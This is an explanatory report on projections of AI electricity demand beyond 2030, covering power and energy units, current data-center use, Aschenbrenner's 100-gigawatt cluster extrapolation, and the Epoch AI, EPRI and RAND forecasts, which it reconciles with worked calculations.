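# Electricity demand projections under transformative AI scenarios beyond 2030

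## Units, definitions and AI's electricity use in 2026

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialized chips, most of them in data centers, which are large buildings that house computer servers and their cooling and electrical equipment. Data centers of all kinds used about 2% of the world's electricity in 2025. Estimates of AI's electricity use after 2030 vary widely. Some writers on AI expect it to use a fifth or more of US electricity within a decade, and a few expect energy use to multiply many times once AI and robots do most work. Utilities, grid operators and energy analysts use other methods to forecast demand, and until recently their forecasts were much lower.

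Much of that gap comes from real disagreement about the future, and some comes from people quoting different quantities as if they were the same.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which something uses or produces electricity, and energy is the amount it uses or produces over a period. A gigawatt (GW), a unit of power, is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that one gigawatt is enough for around 750,000 US homes. A terawatt-hour (TWh), a unit of energy, is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit on household electricity bills. Power and energy are easy to confuse. Even the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, calls the watt "a measure of energy" in a sidebar in *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, when it is a measure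 of power.

A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 GW running all year comes to 8.76 TWh. Dividing annual energy in TWh by 8.76 gives average power in GW. For example, US industrial customers bought 1,042 TWh in 2025 by EIA's count, an average of about 119 GW.

### Capacity and average use

Capacity is the most power that a plant can supply or a data center can draw, and actual use is nearly always lower. At the end of 2025, US power plants had a capacity of about 1,281 GW, according to EIA. Running at full capacity all year, they would have produced about 11,200 TWh. They produced 4,429 TWh, about 40% of that, because solar panels stop at night and many gas plants start up only when demand peaks. A new load that draws a steady 100 GW would equal 8% of US generating capacity but use about 20% of the electricity that US plants generate in a year.

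Load factor is the ratio of a customer's average power demand to its maximum. Data centers have a higher load factor than most customers. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that owners try to run their expensive equipment around the clock, close to full capacity, to earn a return on it. But the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris, points out that operators of new sites install servers gradually and often begin with a larger grid connection than they need.

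*Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), a summary from Bloomberg's energy research arm, gives its totals as installed capacity in gigawatts. Converting them to terawatt-hours requires assuming a load factor. At an illustrative 80%, 1 GW of capacity uses 7.0 TWh a year, compared with 8.76 TWh at full load. Announced projects are an even less direct measure of consumption. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, describes an announcement as a claim on power, land, equipment and political permission, any of which the project may not get.

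### Chips, computing equipment and the whole building

An Nvidia H100, introduced in 2022 and since used as the industry's reference chip, draws at most 700 watts. It runs in a server with ordinary processors and memory, and the server connects to storage and networking equipment. IT power is the power that all this computing equipment draws. Facility power also includes cooling, losses in power conversion, lighting and other building loads. Power usage effectiveness is the ratio of facility power to IT power, so a value of 1.2 means that the facility draws 20% more power than its computing equipment alone.

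According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, servers use around 60% of a modern data center's electricity on average, storage about 5% and networking up to 5%. Cooling uses about 7% in efficient "hyperscale" centers, the very large ones that cloud companies run, and over 30% in less efficient company server rooms. AI chips are only part of the server share, and *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, puts them at less than half of an AI data center's power.

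Publications do not always state whether their figures cover IT equipment alone or whole facilities. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* cites industry data indicating that over 80 GW of US data center capacity could come online by 2030 and consume over 800 TWh a year. But 80 GW running continuously would consume only 701 TWh a year. Most likely, the 80 GW covers IT power and the 800 TWh covers whole facilities.

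### AI and everything else in a data center

Besides running AI, data centers store company records, stream video and run websites, and many estimates of their electricity use include cryptocurrency mining. The IEA found that global data center electricity use rose by 17% in 2025, while use at AI-focused centers rose by 50%. Demand doubles in a little over four years at 17% annual growth and in less than two at 50%. Applying AI's growth rate to the total for all data centers would therefore greatly overestimate future demand.

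The boundary between AI and other computing is also blurry. Mytton observes that AI agents, programs that split a job into many steps and carry them out, rely heavily on ordinary processors, databases and storage. Counting only AI chips leaves out this part of AI's electricity use.

### What share of US electricity is 100 gigawatts?

One conversion recurs in this debate. It comes from Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which projects that a single group of linked AI chips could need 100 GW by about 2030. Running all year, 100 GW uses

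100 × 8.76 = 876 TWh.

The essay puts annual US electricity production at about 4,250 TWh. Dividing 876 TWh by that total gives 20.6%, which is the basis for the phrase "more than 20% of US electricity production".

That percentage compares a new load with today's production. If the country built new plants to serve the load and nothing else changed, production would rise to 5,126 TWh and the load would be 17.1% of it. With *L* for the new load and *P* for present production, the first share is *L*/*P* and the second is *L*/(*P* + *L*). The two are nearly equal for small loads, but the gap widens as the load grows. A load equal to all present production is 100% by the first formula and 50% by the second.

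When energy forecasters give data centers a percentage of US electricity in a future year, they normally mean a share of that year's total, including data centers. If all other demand stayed at today's level, a new load would have to use about 1,060 TWh a year, or 121 GW continuously, to reach 20% of the total. Other demand will probably grow too, which would raise the amount required.

The answer also depends slightly on which total is used. The 4,429 TWh above covers every US plant of at least one megawatt. EIA (2026) gives about 4,260 TWh for the electric power sector alone, which excludes plants that factories and other businesses run mainly for themselves. Consumption is lower than generation because some electricity is lost as heat in the wires. It reached a record 4,195 TWh in 2025, according to the EIA figures in Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into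 sharp focus* (2026). Retail sales, which exclude electricity that businesses generate and use on their own premises, were 4,058 TWh.

| US total for 2025 | TWh | 876 TWh as a share of it | Share if the 876 TWh is added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, all plants of 1 megawatt or more | 4,429 | 19.8% | 16.5% |
| Generation, electric power sector only | 4,260 | 20.6% | 17.1% |
| Consumption | 4,195 | 20.9% | 17.3% |
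| Retail sales | 4,058 | 21.6% | 17.8% |

A steady demand of 100 GW is between a sixth and slightly over a fifth of US electricity, depending on which total is used. US retail electricity sales grew by 83 TWh in 2025, and the hypothetical 100 GW load equals more than ten years of growth at that pace.

### Where consumption stands

US electricity demand is growing again, though more slowly than claims about AI suggest. The EIA expected consumption to rise by 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year in 2026* (2026).

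BloombergNEF estimated in July 2026 that data centers use 5.9% of US electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. That share of the 2025 US total is close to 250 TWh, or an average of about 28 GW. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, gives a lower current share of 4% to 5%.

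The dates of the underlying data may explain the difference between BloombergNEF's figure and EPRI's. Mytton compares three main US estimates, which agree closely: 176 TWh for 2023 from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 183 TWh for 2024 from the IEA, and 177 to 192 TWh for 2024 from EPRI. Earlier estimates did not agree closely, and when he reviewed 258 of them in 2022, he found only two reliable sources. If US data centers' electricity use had grown from 183 TWh at the worldwide rate of 17% in both 2025 and 2026, it would now be about 250 TWh, or just under 6% of the US total, so both figures can be roughly right.

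AI's share of US electricity use is uncertain, but Ostrovsky puts it at "only a few percent" of annual consumption as of mid-2026, well below air conditioning (12%) and lighting (8%). The IEA estimates that all data centers worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW.

### Epoch AI's estimate of 30 gigawatts

The most widely useful worldwide figure for AI alone is Epoch AI's estimate that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. Epoch AI bases this estimate on sales rather than metered electricity use.

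Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei rarely publish how many AI chips of each type they have delivered, so You, Somala and Edelman (2025) estimate the counts in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*. For AMD, they estimate quarterly revenue from AI chips, divide it among the models on sale, and then divide each model's share by its average price. For Amazon, they rely largely on the size of known data centers. The resulting counts are rough. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound of most 90% confidence intervals is about twice the lower bound.

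Epoch then multiplies each count by the chip's rated power, the most that the chip can draw for a sustained period, and multiplies the sum by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other infrastructure. A million H100s would need 0.7 GW for the chips alone and 1.75 GW for the whole data center. By the same method, the 30 GW total includes about 12 GW for chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the hardware in Epoch's database needed "over 10 gigawatts". That number is much lower probably because it covers only the chips. H100-equivalents measure computing capacity, so a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, however much power it draws.

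The multiplier of 2.5 is uncertain. Epoch derived it from one recent Nvidia server design, but in its chip database it describes total power as "roughly twice" that of the chips. A multiplier of 2 would lower the estimate from 30 GW to 24 GW.

Actual consumption is lower than 30 GW for other reasons. The estimate assumes that every chip runs at full rated power at the same time. It also includes some chips that had not yet been installed, because Epoch AI counts chips on delivery. Finally, 30 GW describes the stock at the end of 2025, after a year of very fast growth. Drawing 30 GW all year would use 263 TWh, more than half of the IEA's total for all data centers in 2025. If the stock doubled during the year, which is about the pace Ostrovsky reports for data center power requirements, its average over 2025 was nearer 22 GW, or 190 TWh for the year, before allowing for idle or uninstalled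 chips.

Grid planners have to consider capacity because power plants and lines must be able to meet maximum demand. By that measure, the world's AI chips already needed about 31 GW, roughly as much as New York State uses at its peak.

### Forecasts, scenarios and transformative AI

A forecast states what its author thinks most likely, while a scenario works out what follows from certain assumptions, sometimes with a probability attached. EIA's short-term outlook is a forecast, but the agency describes its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), which contains eleven scenarios, as "not a set of predictions". BloombergNEF likewise publishes a forecast for US data centers alongside a scenario that is derived from expected chip sales and assumes no limits on energy supply. People often drop this distinction when they repeat the figures. Mytton remarks that extreme high-end scenarios help an estimate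 get press coverage but are less useful as a guide to consumption.

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition depends on AI's effects, not on its design or level of intelligence. Projections of electricity demand under transformative AI therefore need to cover the factories, mines and robots of the transformed economy as well as its data centers.

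There are four competing views of electricity demand after 2030. Some people extrapolate past growth in compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI, and convert the result into gigawatts. Energy-sector forecasters start from equipment shipments, construction projects and requests for grid connections, then judge how much of this will become real load. Sceptics expect efficiency gains and projects that never get built to keep demand well below the high projections, and they point to earlier predictions of runaway computer electricity use that proved wrong. A smaller group looks beyond data centers to an economy run by AI and robots, where energy use would depend on how fast machines could build more machines.

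## The 100-gigawatt cluster: extrapolating the largest training run

A training run, the computation that produces an AI model, can use tens of thousands of chips for months. The chips exchange results constantly, so developers link them into a cluster, usually at one site. The best-known extrapolation of AI's electricity demand is for a single such cluster.

### From GPT-4 to 100 gigawatts

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness (June 2024) starts its projection from GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022. OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to outside estimates. An H100 is two to three times as fast as an A100, so Aschenbrenner counted the cluster as roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

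He then assumed that the largest cluster would grow in line with training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, which had been rising by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) a year. At that rate, the cluster would grow tenfold every two years and 10,000-fold in eight.

For power, he allowed 1 kilowatt (kW) per H100-equivalent. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the total for a 700-watt H100, with cooling, networking and storage, at about 1,400 watts. Aschenbrenner rounded down, apparently to leave room for better chips, and used the same figure for every year. The result for 2030 is

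10,000 × 10,000 × 1 kW = 100 million kW = 100 GW.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | $1 trillion or more | 100 GW |

For the cost column, Aschenbrenner assumed that each dollar would buy about 35% more compute every year, which lowered the cost of a cluster 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's from $5 trillion at 2022 compute prices to $1 trillion. For the power column, he made no such yearly allowance for compute per watt, because he thought that gains there would be "somewhat limited" once chips used the least precise arithmetic that AI can tolerate. Much of the later disagreement about the 100 GW figure stems from this choice.

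He called the numbers rough. He also thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The trillion-dollar cluster was for whatever came next, or for AGI if it proved harder to build than he expected.

Aschenbrenner's figure of over 20% of US electricity assumes the cluster runs at full power all year. Epoch AI reports that large AI data centers typically average 60–80% of capacity. At those rates, a 100 GW cluster would use 526 to 701 TWh a year, or 12–16% of the US production total he used.

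### His case that someone would build it

The trend continues only if companies keep paying for it, and Aschenbrenner argued that revenue would persuade them to. OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly doubled in six months, from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. At that pace, an AI company with $10 billion in annualized revenue in early 2025 would reach $100 billion in mid-2026. He thought this was easy to imagine, since Microsoft Office has about 350 million paid subscribers, and a third of them paying $100 a month for an AI add-on would bring in $140 billion a year. He also argued that white-collar wages total tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, so AI that could do even a fraction of that work would pay for the cluster.

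He also compared the spending with earlier investment booms. He expected total AI investment to reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3% of US GDP, which would make it one of the largest buildouts in history but not the largest. The Manhattan and Apollo programs peaked at 0.4% of GDP. But British investors put 40% of a year's GDP into railways between 1841 and 1850, equivalent to about $11 trillion for the United States today, and China has invested over 40% of its GDP every year for two decades.

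He considered electricity the tightest constraint on supply. US generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade, and people in San Francisco were already asking where to find 10 GW. He proposed using natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale formations around Pennsylvania produced about 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough to generate 250 GW in combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's hot exhaust to run a steam turbine. He estimated that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells. Forty drilling rigs, each completing three wells a month, could drill them in ten months. The power plants would cost under $1,000 per kW, or about $100 billion, and take about two years to build.

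His well count is somewhat low by his own figures. He assumed that a new well yields 0.01 billion cubic feet a day, so 1,200 wells would yield 12 billion. That is a third of the region's production and would support about 83 GW in combined-cycle plants or 50 GW in simpler generators. Reaching 100 GW would take 1,440 wells with combined-cycle plants or 2,400 with simpler generators. Replacing the wells as they ran dry would take six rigs rather than the one he thought sufficient, because at a lifetime yield of 20 billion cubic feet per well, about 18 new wells would be needed each month.

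These corrections add months to the schedule but barely weaken the argument, since the Marcellus had about 80 rigs operating as recently as 2019. Aschenbrenner expected turbines and generators to be harder to get than gas. He called the remaining barriers (climate commitments, slow permits and utility regulation) "entirely self-made" and wanted governments to remove them so that the clusters would not be built in Middle Eastern autocracies offering cheap power.

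### The Epoch AI and EPRI forecast

*Scaling Intelligence*, published by Epoch AI and EPRI in August 2025, uses two methods to forecast the peak power of the largest single training run. It projects 1–2 GW in 2028 and 4–16 GW in 2030.

Epoch estimated how much power the leading training runs drew from the number and type of chips used for each published model, and found that it has grown 2.2 times a year since 2018. On that trend, a leading run drew about 80 MW at the start of 2025 and would draw about 4 GW at the start of 2030 if growth continued at the same rate.

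The other method breaks that growth into parts. The energy for a training run is the number of calculations divided by the number that the hardware performs per unit of energy. Dividing again by the length of the run gives the power. The growth rates follow the same rule:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length).

Historically, training compute has grown roughly fourfold a year, while energy efficiency has improved by roughly 40% a year and training runs have lengthened by roughly 26% a year. These figures imply that the power demand of the largest training run grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.3, each year, which is close to the measured trend.

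EPRI assumes compute will keep growing at its measured rate of 4.2 times a year. Efficiency improves by 33% a year in one case and 52% in the other. The lower figure averages two historical trends, 40% for nine widely used AI chips and 26% for a broader set of 47. The higher one adds a one-time doubling from training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which takes less circuitry and energy per calculation.

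Recent large training runs have lasted about 100 days. If they kept lengthening at the historical rate of 26% a year, they would last 400 days within six years. There is little point in a run much longer than 14 or 15 months, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will finish at the same time with a better model. Developers who release something new every few months have reason to stop well short of that. The forecast therefore uses a growth rate of only 10–20% a year for run length, which means clusters have to grow faster if compute is to keep growing at the same rate.

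Drawing these rates at random from their likely ranges thousands of times gives a median growth in power of 2.6 times a year, with 80% of results between 2.2 and 2.9. Power that starts at 80 MW and grows 2.9 times a year reaches 16 GW in 2030.

The range is narrower than the real uncertainty. The largest known run at the time, for xAI's Grok 3, drew about 150 MW, and starting from that figure would give 8–31 GW. Power demand could also be lower than forecast, because developers who cannot lengthen their runs may accept slower growth in compute, as EPRI acknowledges. The forecast also omits limits on power supply, and it leaves open whether anyone could supply 10 GW to a single run by 2030. A separate Epoch AI study of AI supercomputers found that the power demand of the largest ones had doubled every year, a trend that would lead to 9 GW in 2030.

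### Why 100 gigawatts becomes 7, or 30

Aschenbrenner's number is higher even though he assumed slower growth in compute, at 3.2x a year against 4.2x in the later study. Over eight years, that difference compounds to almost a factor of ten. Had he combined the 4.2x rate with his fixed 1 kW per H100-equivalent, he would have projected nearly 1,000 GW.

Efficiency explains most of the gap. If efficiency improves by 40% a year from 2022 to 2030, it rises by a factor of 1.4⁸, or about 15. If an H100-equivalent needed 1 kW in 2022, it would need less than 0.07 kW in 2030, and 100 million of them would draw about 7 GW. At 26% a year, efficiency rises sixfold and the cluster draws 16 GW.

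This simple correction goes too far, because 1 kW per H100-equivalent was too low for the hardware of 2022. EPRI puts GPT-4's cluster at 22 MW, or 2.2 kW per H100-equivalent, more than twice Aschenbrenner's figure. His 1 kW is closer to the best hardware of 2026. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus 2 data center had about 946 MW of IT power and about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. That comes to 0.86 kW each, or about 1.2 kW if cooling and other overhead add 40%. Starting from 2026 leaves only four years of further efficiency gains before 2030.

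| Starting point | Yearly efficiency gain | Power for 100 million H100-equivalents in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kW in 2022 (Aschenbrenner) | none | 100 GW |
| 1 kW in 2022 | 40% | 7 GW |
| 1 kW in 2022 | 26% | 16 GW |
| 2.2 kW in 2022 (GPT-4, by EPRI's figure) | 40% | 15 GW |
| 1.2 kW in 2026 (Colossus 2, with overhead) | 40% | 31 GW |
| 1.2 kW in 2026 | 26% | 48 GW |

The rows that start from 2026 deserve more weight because they use the most recent hardware and extrapolate over the shortest period. They suggest that the cluster in Aschenbrenner's table would need between a third and a half of the power he gave it. Longer training runs would lower this further. He applied the growth in training compute directly to the size of the cluster, which assumes that runs stay the same length. If runs lengthen by 15% a year from 2026, a cluster four-sevenths the size could do the same work by 2030,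 reducing the power needed from 31 GW to 18 GW.

Data on single sites support his growth rate for compute. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. The record for power has doubled every ten months, or 2.3 times a year. Dividing the first annual rate by the second implies efficiency gains of about 43% a year. That may be a little high, because the same site does not always hold both records. Between xAI's first Colossus in 2024 and Colossus 2, the gain was nearer 30% a year.

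Aschenbrenner wrote that if chips became unexpectedly efficient, he would expect developers to use the same power and get more compute. This is a version of the rebound effect, in which efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it. EPRI accepts that an efficiency breakthrough might have this result, especially if power is what limits cluster size.

But power is a small part of the total cost. Aschenbrenner estimates about $100 billion for the gas plants and over $1 trillion for the cluster. At 0.3 kW per H100-equivalent, using the full 100 GW would take over 300 million H100-equivalents, three times the number in his table. His reply therefore works only if the budget also grows to cover the extra chips.

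### What a trillion dollars buys

The budget gives a separate estimate of the cluster's size. In 2024, a cluster of 100,000 H100s drew about 150 MW and cost roughly $4 billion. At that price, $1 trillion buys about 37 GW.

The estimate for newer hardware is similar. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) estimates that a 10 GW cluster would cost about $90 billion for buildings and $150 billion for servers, or $24 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $1 trillion buys about 42 GW. The price per gigawatt should stay roughly stable until 2030 if compute per dollar and compute per watt both keep improving by 30–40% a year, since each gigawatt would then hold more compute at a lower price per unit of compute. A 100 GW cluster would cost about $2.5 trillion, and the 4–16 GW in the Epoch and EPRI forecast would cost roughly $100 billion to $400 billion.

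No one may have $1 trillion to spend on one cluster in 2030. A 2025 essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates that the cost of the largest training system has been growing by 2.35 times a year. At that rate, it would reach $140 billion in 2028, which the essay treats as borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which it considers unlikely unless AI has become far more capable by then. At $24–27 billion per gigawatt, $770 billion would buy about 30 GW.

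The cost trend's 30 GW for 2030 is well above the 4–16 GW from Epoch and EPRI. Both extrapolate past growth, but the cost trend starts from an entire site, OpenAI's 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, as planned for 2026. The Epoch and EPRI trend starts from training runs that had already produced published models, and these lag behind construction. Companies also rarely give a whole site to one run, so a 30 GW cluster and a largest run of 10 GW could both be correct for 2030.

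Construction time may slow the spending. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Renting chips takes almost no time, building a large data center takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. Investors who want to see a return before committing to the next tenfold increase therefore wait longer each time. If the current trend continued, a leading developer would own $1 trillion of compute around 2030, but with these delays it would take until about 2035. The $1 trillion covers all the compute the company owns, so a cluster for a single training run would be smaller.

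### One run at many sites

Aschenbrenner noted that a cluster of this size would be much easier to power if developers could spread it over 100 locations. The October 2025 Epoch AI study tested that idea on a 10 GW run. It divides the run among 23 sites from Illinois to Georgia, each next to an existing gas plant with 300–800 MW of spare capacity, and connects them in a ring with 4,800 km of optical fiber.

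Every site keeps a full copy of the model. At each training step, a site processes its share of a large batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, should change. The sites then exchange and combine these corrections, and all update their copies before the next step begins.

The exchange has to be fast enough that chips do not sit idle. In the study's example, a model with 72 trillion parameters trains for about 100 days in 1.8 million steps, which leaves just under five seconds per step. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fiber. Sending the corrections takes longer, because each link has to carry as much data as the whole model contains. With links of 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, the exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips waited during every exchange,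 the run would last only about five days longer.

The network would cost about $410 million, less than 0.2% of the $240 billion for buildings and servers. The main drawbacks are that more links mean more failures, the company has to obtain permits in many jurisdictions, and a future training method might need faster communication than the fiber allows. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single large sites while they can get them, and to split runs across sites once they need more than about 10 GW. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several metropolitan areas, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes Microsoft and Google as building linked sites of around a gigawatt each.

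Spreading a training run across sites avoids the need to find 10 GW in one place, which is difficult because US utilities hesitate to promise so much to one customer and the highest-capacity US transmission routes carry only 6–7 GW over long distances. It does not reduce the total power needed. At the study's average of about 435 MW per site, a 100 GW run would need 230 sites. If it used 100 sites, each would need 1 GW, about the size of the largest AI data center operating in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The October study cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the US grid has room for 76 GW of new data centers if they cut back their power use for 22 hours a year. A 100 GW cluster would exceed that by 24 GW, which new power plants would have to supply.

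### If the trends continue after 2030

On the Epoch and EPRI growth rates, a 100 GW run would arrive only a few years later than Aschenbrenner projected.

| Growth in power | Largest run or cluster in 2030 | Reaches 100 GW | In 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times a year (Aschenbrenner) | 100 GW | 2030 | 32,000 GW |
| 2.9 (upper Epoch and EPRI rate) | 16 GW | 2031 | 3,400 GW |
| 2.6 (median) | 10 GW | 2032 | 1,100 GW |
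| 2.2 (measured trend) | 4 GW | 2034 | 210 GW |

The 2035 column extrapolates the four growth rates, and no one forecasts these values. US power plants produced an average of 506 GW in 2025, which would be enough to power the 2035 run only at the slowest rate. The cluster for that run would still cost about $5 trillion at current prices. At the median rate, the cluster would cost as much as the whole US economy produced in 2024.

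EPRI concludes that compute growth will almost certainly slow by the 2030s "absent a drastically transformed economy". Epoch AI likewise calls compute growth the main source of uncertainty after 2030, when a leading model may require hundreds of billions of dollars up front and more power than the largest power plants produce. EPRI's exception matters because Aschenbrenner expected such a transformation. If AI did a substantial share of white-collar work by 2030, a $5 trillion cluster would be a much smaller part of what the economy could afford.

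If AI earns less than that, the largest cluster's power demand could level off. Once budgets stop rising, compute can grow only as fast as it gets cheaper, which *Slowdown After 2028* puts at about 1.4 times a year. If chips also became 40% more energy-efficient each year, the largest cluster would keep gaining compute at that rate without using more power.

Efficiency cannot improve at that pace forever. EPRI cites a 2023 estimate that processors of the current type could become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient before reaching physical limits. Improving at 30–50% a year, they would reach the low end of that range in 10 to 15 years. If that is the limit, further growth in compute would then require equal growth in power.

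## Projections of total AI power from compute growth

Even the largest training run uses only a small share of the world's AI chips. xAI's run for Grok 3 drew about 150 MW in early 2025, or 1.5% of the 10 GW that EPRI assumed for all AI worldwide at the time. The other chips trained smaller models, ran experiments or served users. Projections of AI's total power demand therefore start from the whole stock of chips, or from what the industry spends on them.

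### Aschenbrenner's projection for all AI

A second table in Situational Awareness covers AI worldwide. Aschenbrenner assumed that total investment would double every year. He expected the largest cluster to grow faster than that, because a few leading companies would take a rising share of the chips.

| Year | Annual AI investment | Chips shipped that year (H100-equivalents) | Power as a share of US electricity production | The same in GW |
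|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10 |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | 24 |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 97 |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | 485 |

The last column converts his percentages to average power, using his figure of 4,250 TWh for annual US production.

The 100% for 2030 expresses AI's electricity use as a share of US production. It does not mean that AI would take all American electricity, because, as Aschenbrenner noted, not all of the chips would be in the United States. World electricity consumption is a better comparison. *The Environmental Impact of AI Servers and Sustainable Solutions* (2026) equates 945 TWh with roughly 3% of world consumption in 2030, which implies a total of about 31,500 TWh. Aschenbrenner's 4,250 TWh would be about 13% of that.

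His power column seems to cover only the chips shipped in a single year. At the 1 kW he assumed per chip, the 100 million H100-equivalents shipped in 2028 would draw 100 GW, which almost exactly matches the 20% in the table. Chips from earlier years would still be running, and when shipments double annually, including those older chips nearly doubles the total. On the other hand, he allowed only about $16 billion of investment per gigawatt in 2030. At the $24–27 billion per gigawatt that recent clusters cost, that year's $8 trillion would buy about 300–330 GW. With both corrections, all the chips in use in 2030 would need around 600 GW.

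The weak point of Aschenbrenner's projection is the investment it requires. He equates $11 trillion a year with 40% of US GDP, so the $8 trillion he projects for 2030 would be more than a quarter. He thought spending above $10 trillion a year would become plausible if AGI substantially raised economic growth. The 2030 figure is not far below that, so it probably requires AI to have already begun transforming the economy.

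### Why one growth rate gives both 140 and 327 gigawatts

RAND, an American policy research organization, published a projection of worldwide AI power demand in January 2025. Its newsletter summary, *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), reports that AI data centers could need 10 GW of additional capacity in 2025, 68 GW in total by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, puts the 2025 total in this series at about 21 GW. The projections are for a scenario in which the supply of AI chips keeps growing exponentially, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*.

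In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI assumed that AI capacity was 10 GW at the beginning of the year, close to RAND's estimate of 10.7 GW. They checked this against the IEA's and RAND's finding that AI accounted for about 15% of data centers' electricity use in 2024, which is 7 GW on average, or about 10 GW of capacity at 70% utilization. One of their projections uses RAND's growth rate of 70% a year, a middle estimate of how fast chip production could expand, but reaches 140 GW worldwide in 2030, less than half of RAND's figure.

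Much of the gap comes from the date. Five years of growth at 70% turn 10 GW into

10 × 1.7⁵ = 142 GW,

which takes the projection from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030. RAND added 10 GW to its 10.7 GW to get the figure for 2025, so it was counting capacity at the end of each year. Its 327 GW therefore falls a full year later, and a sixth year of growth raises 142 GW to 241 GW. The remaining difference comes from RAND's slightly higher starting point and faster early growth. Its total nearly doubles in 2025 and then grows by about 80% a year until 2027. Two projections for "2030" can differ by 70% simply because one refers to January and the other to December.

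### EPRI's range for the United States

The 70% rate is the highest of four that EPRI tried.

| What the projection extrapolates | Annual growth | World, 2030 | United States, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed Nvidia compute (2.3 times a year), divided by efficiency gains (1.4 times) | 64% | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| Chip production, at RAND's rate | 70% | 140 GW | 70 GW |
| Cloud companies' investment, at its 2025 growth rate | 40% | 100 GW | 50 GW |
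| Cloud companies' investment, as Bloomberg Intelligence forecast it | 5% | 60 GW | 30 GW |

In the two investment rows, the percentage is the yearly growth in capacity added, and existing capacity stays in use. Bloomberg expected the largest cloud companies to invest $371 billion in AI in 2025. About half would go to chips, enough for roughly 5 million of Nvidia's B200s. Including its share of servers and cooling, each chip draws close to 2 kW, which makes 10 GW in total. EPRI assumed that power per dollar would stay about the same. If companies add 10 GW in 2025 and increase that amount by 5% each year, the world total reaches about 65 GW by 2030, close to the figure in the table. The same calculation with 40% growth gives about 120 GW, so the 100 GW in the third row looks somewhat low.

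EPRI's headline estimate, which follows the three faster of four projections, is that US AI power capacity could grow from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030. Under the slowest projection, US capacity still rises sixfold in five years. EPRI cautioned that none of the four is robust evidence about the end of the decade, since all but the slowest require investment to keep growing quickly.

All the US figures are also based on the assumption that half of the world's AI capacity is in the United States. The evidence that EPRI cites is consistent with a larger share. The country accounted for 45% of electricity use by all data centers, but 75% of the computing performance in a dataset of known AI supercomputers. At a 75% share, the three faster projections would imply 75–105 GW in the United States.

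### Forecasts in which growth slows

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a more detailed model with its *AI 2027* scenario. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, built up the world's stock of AI compute from the output of chip factories. He expected manufacturers to double the capacity of the production lines that package chips and make their memory each year. Because newer designs are harder to make, he reduced this to growth of 1.65 times a year in the total area of AI chips produced. A given area of chip also gains about 35% in performance annually. Together these give

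1.65 × 1.35 = 2.2 times as much compute a year,

enough to take the stock from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

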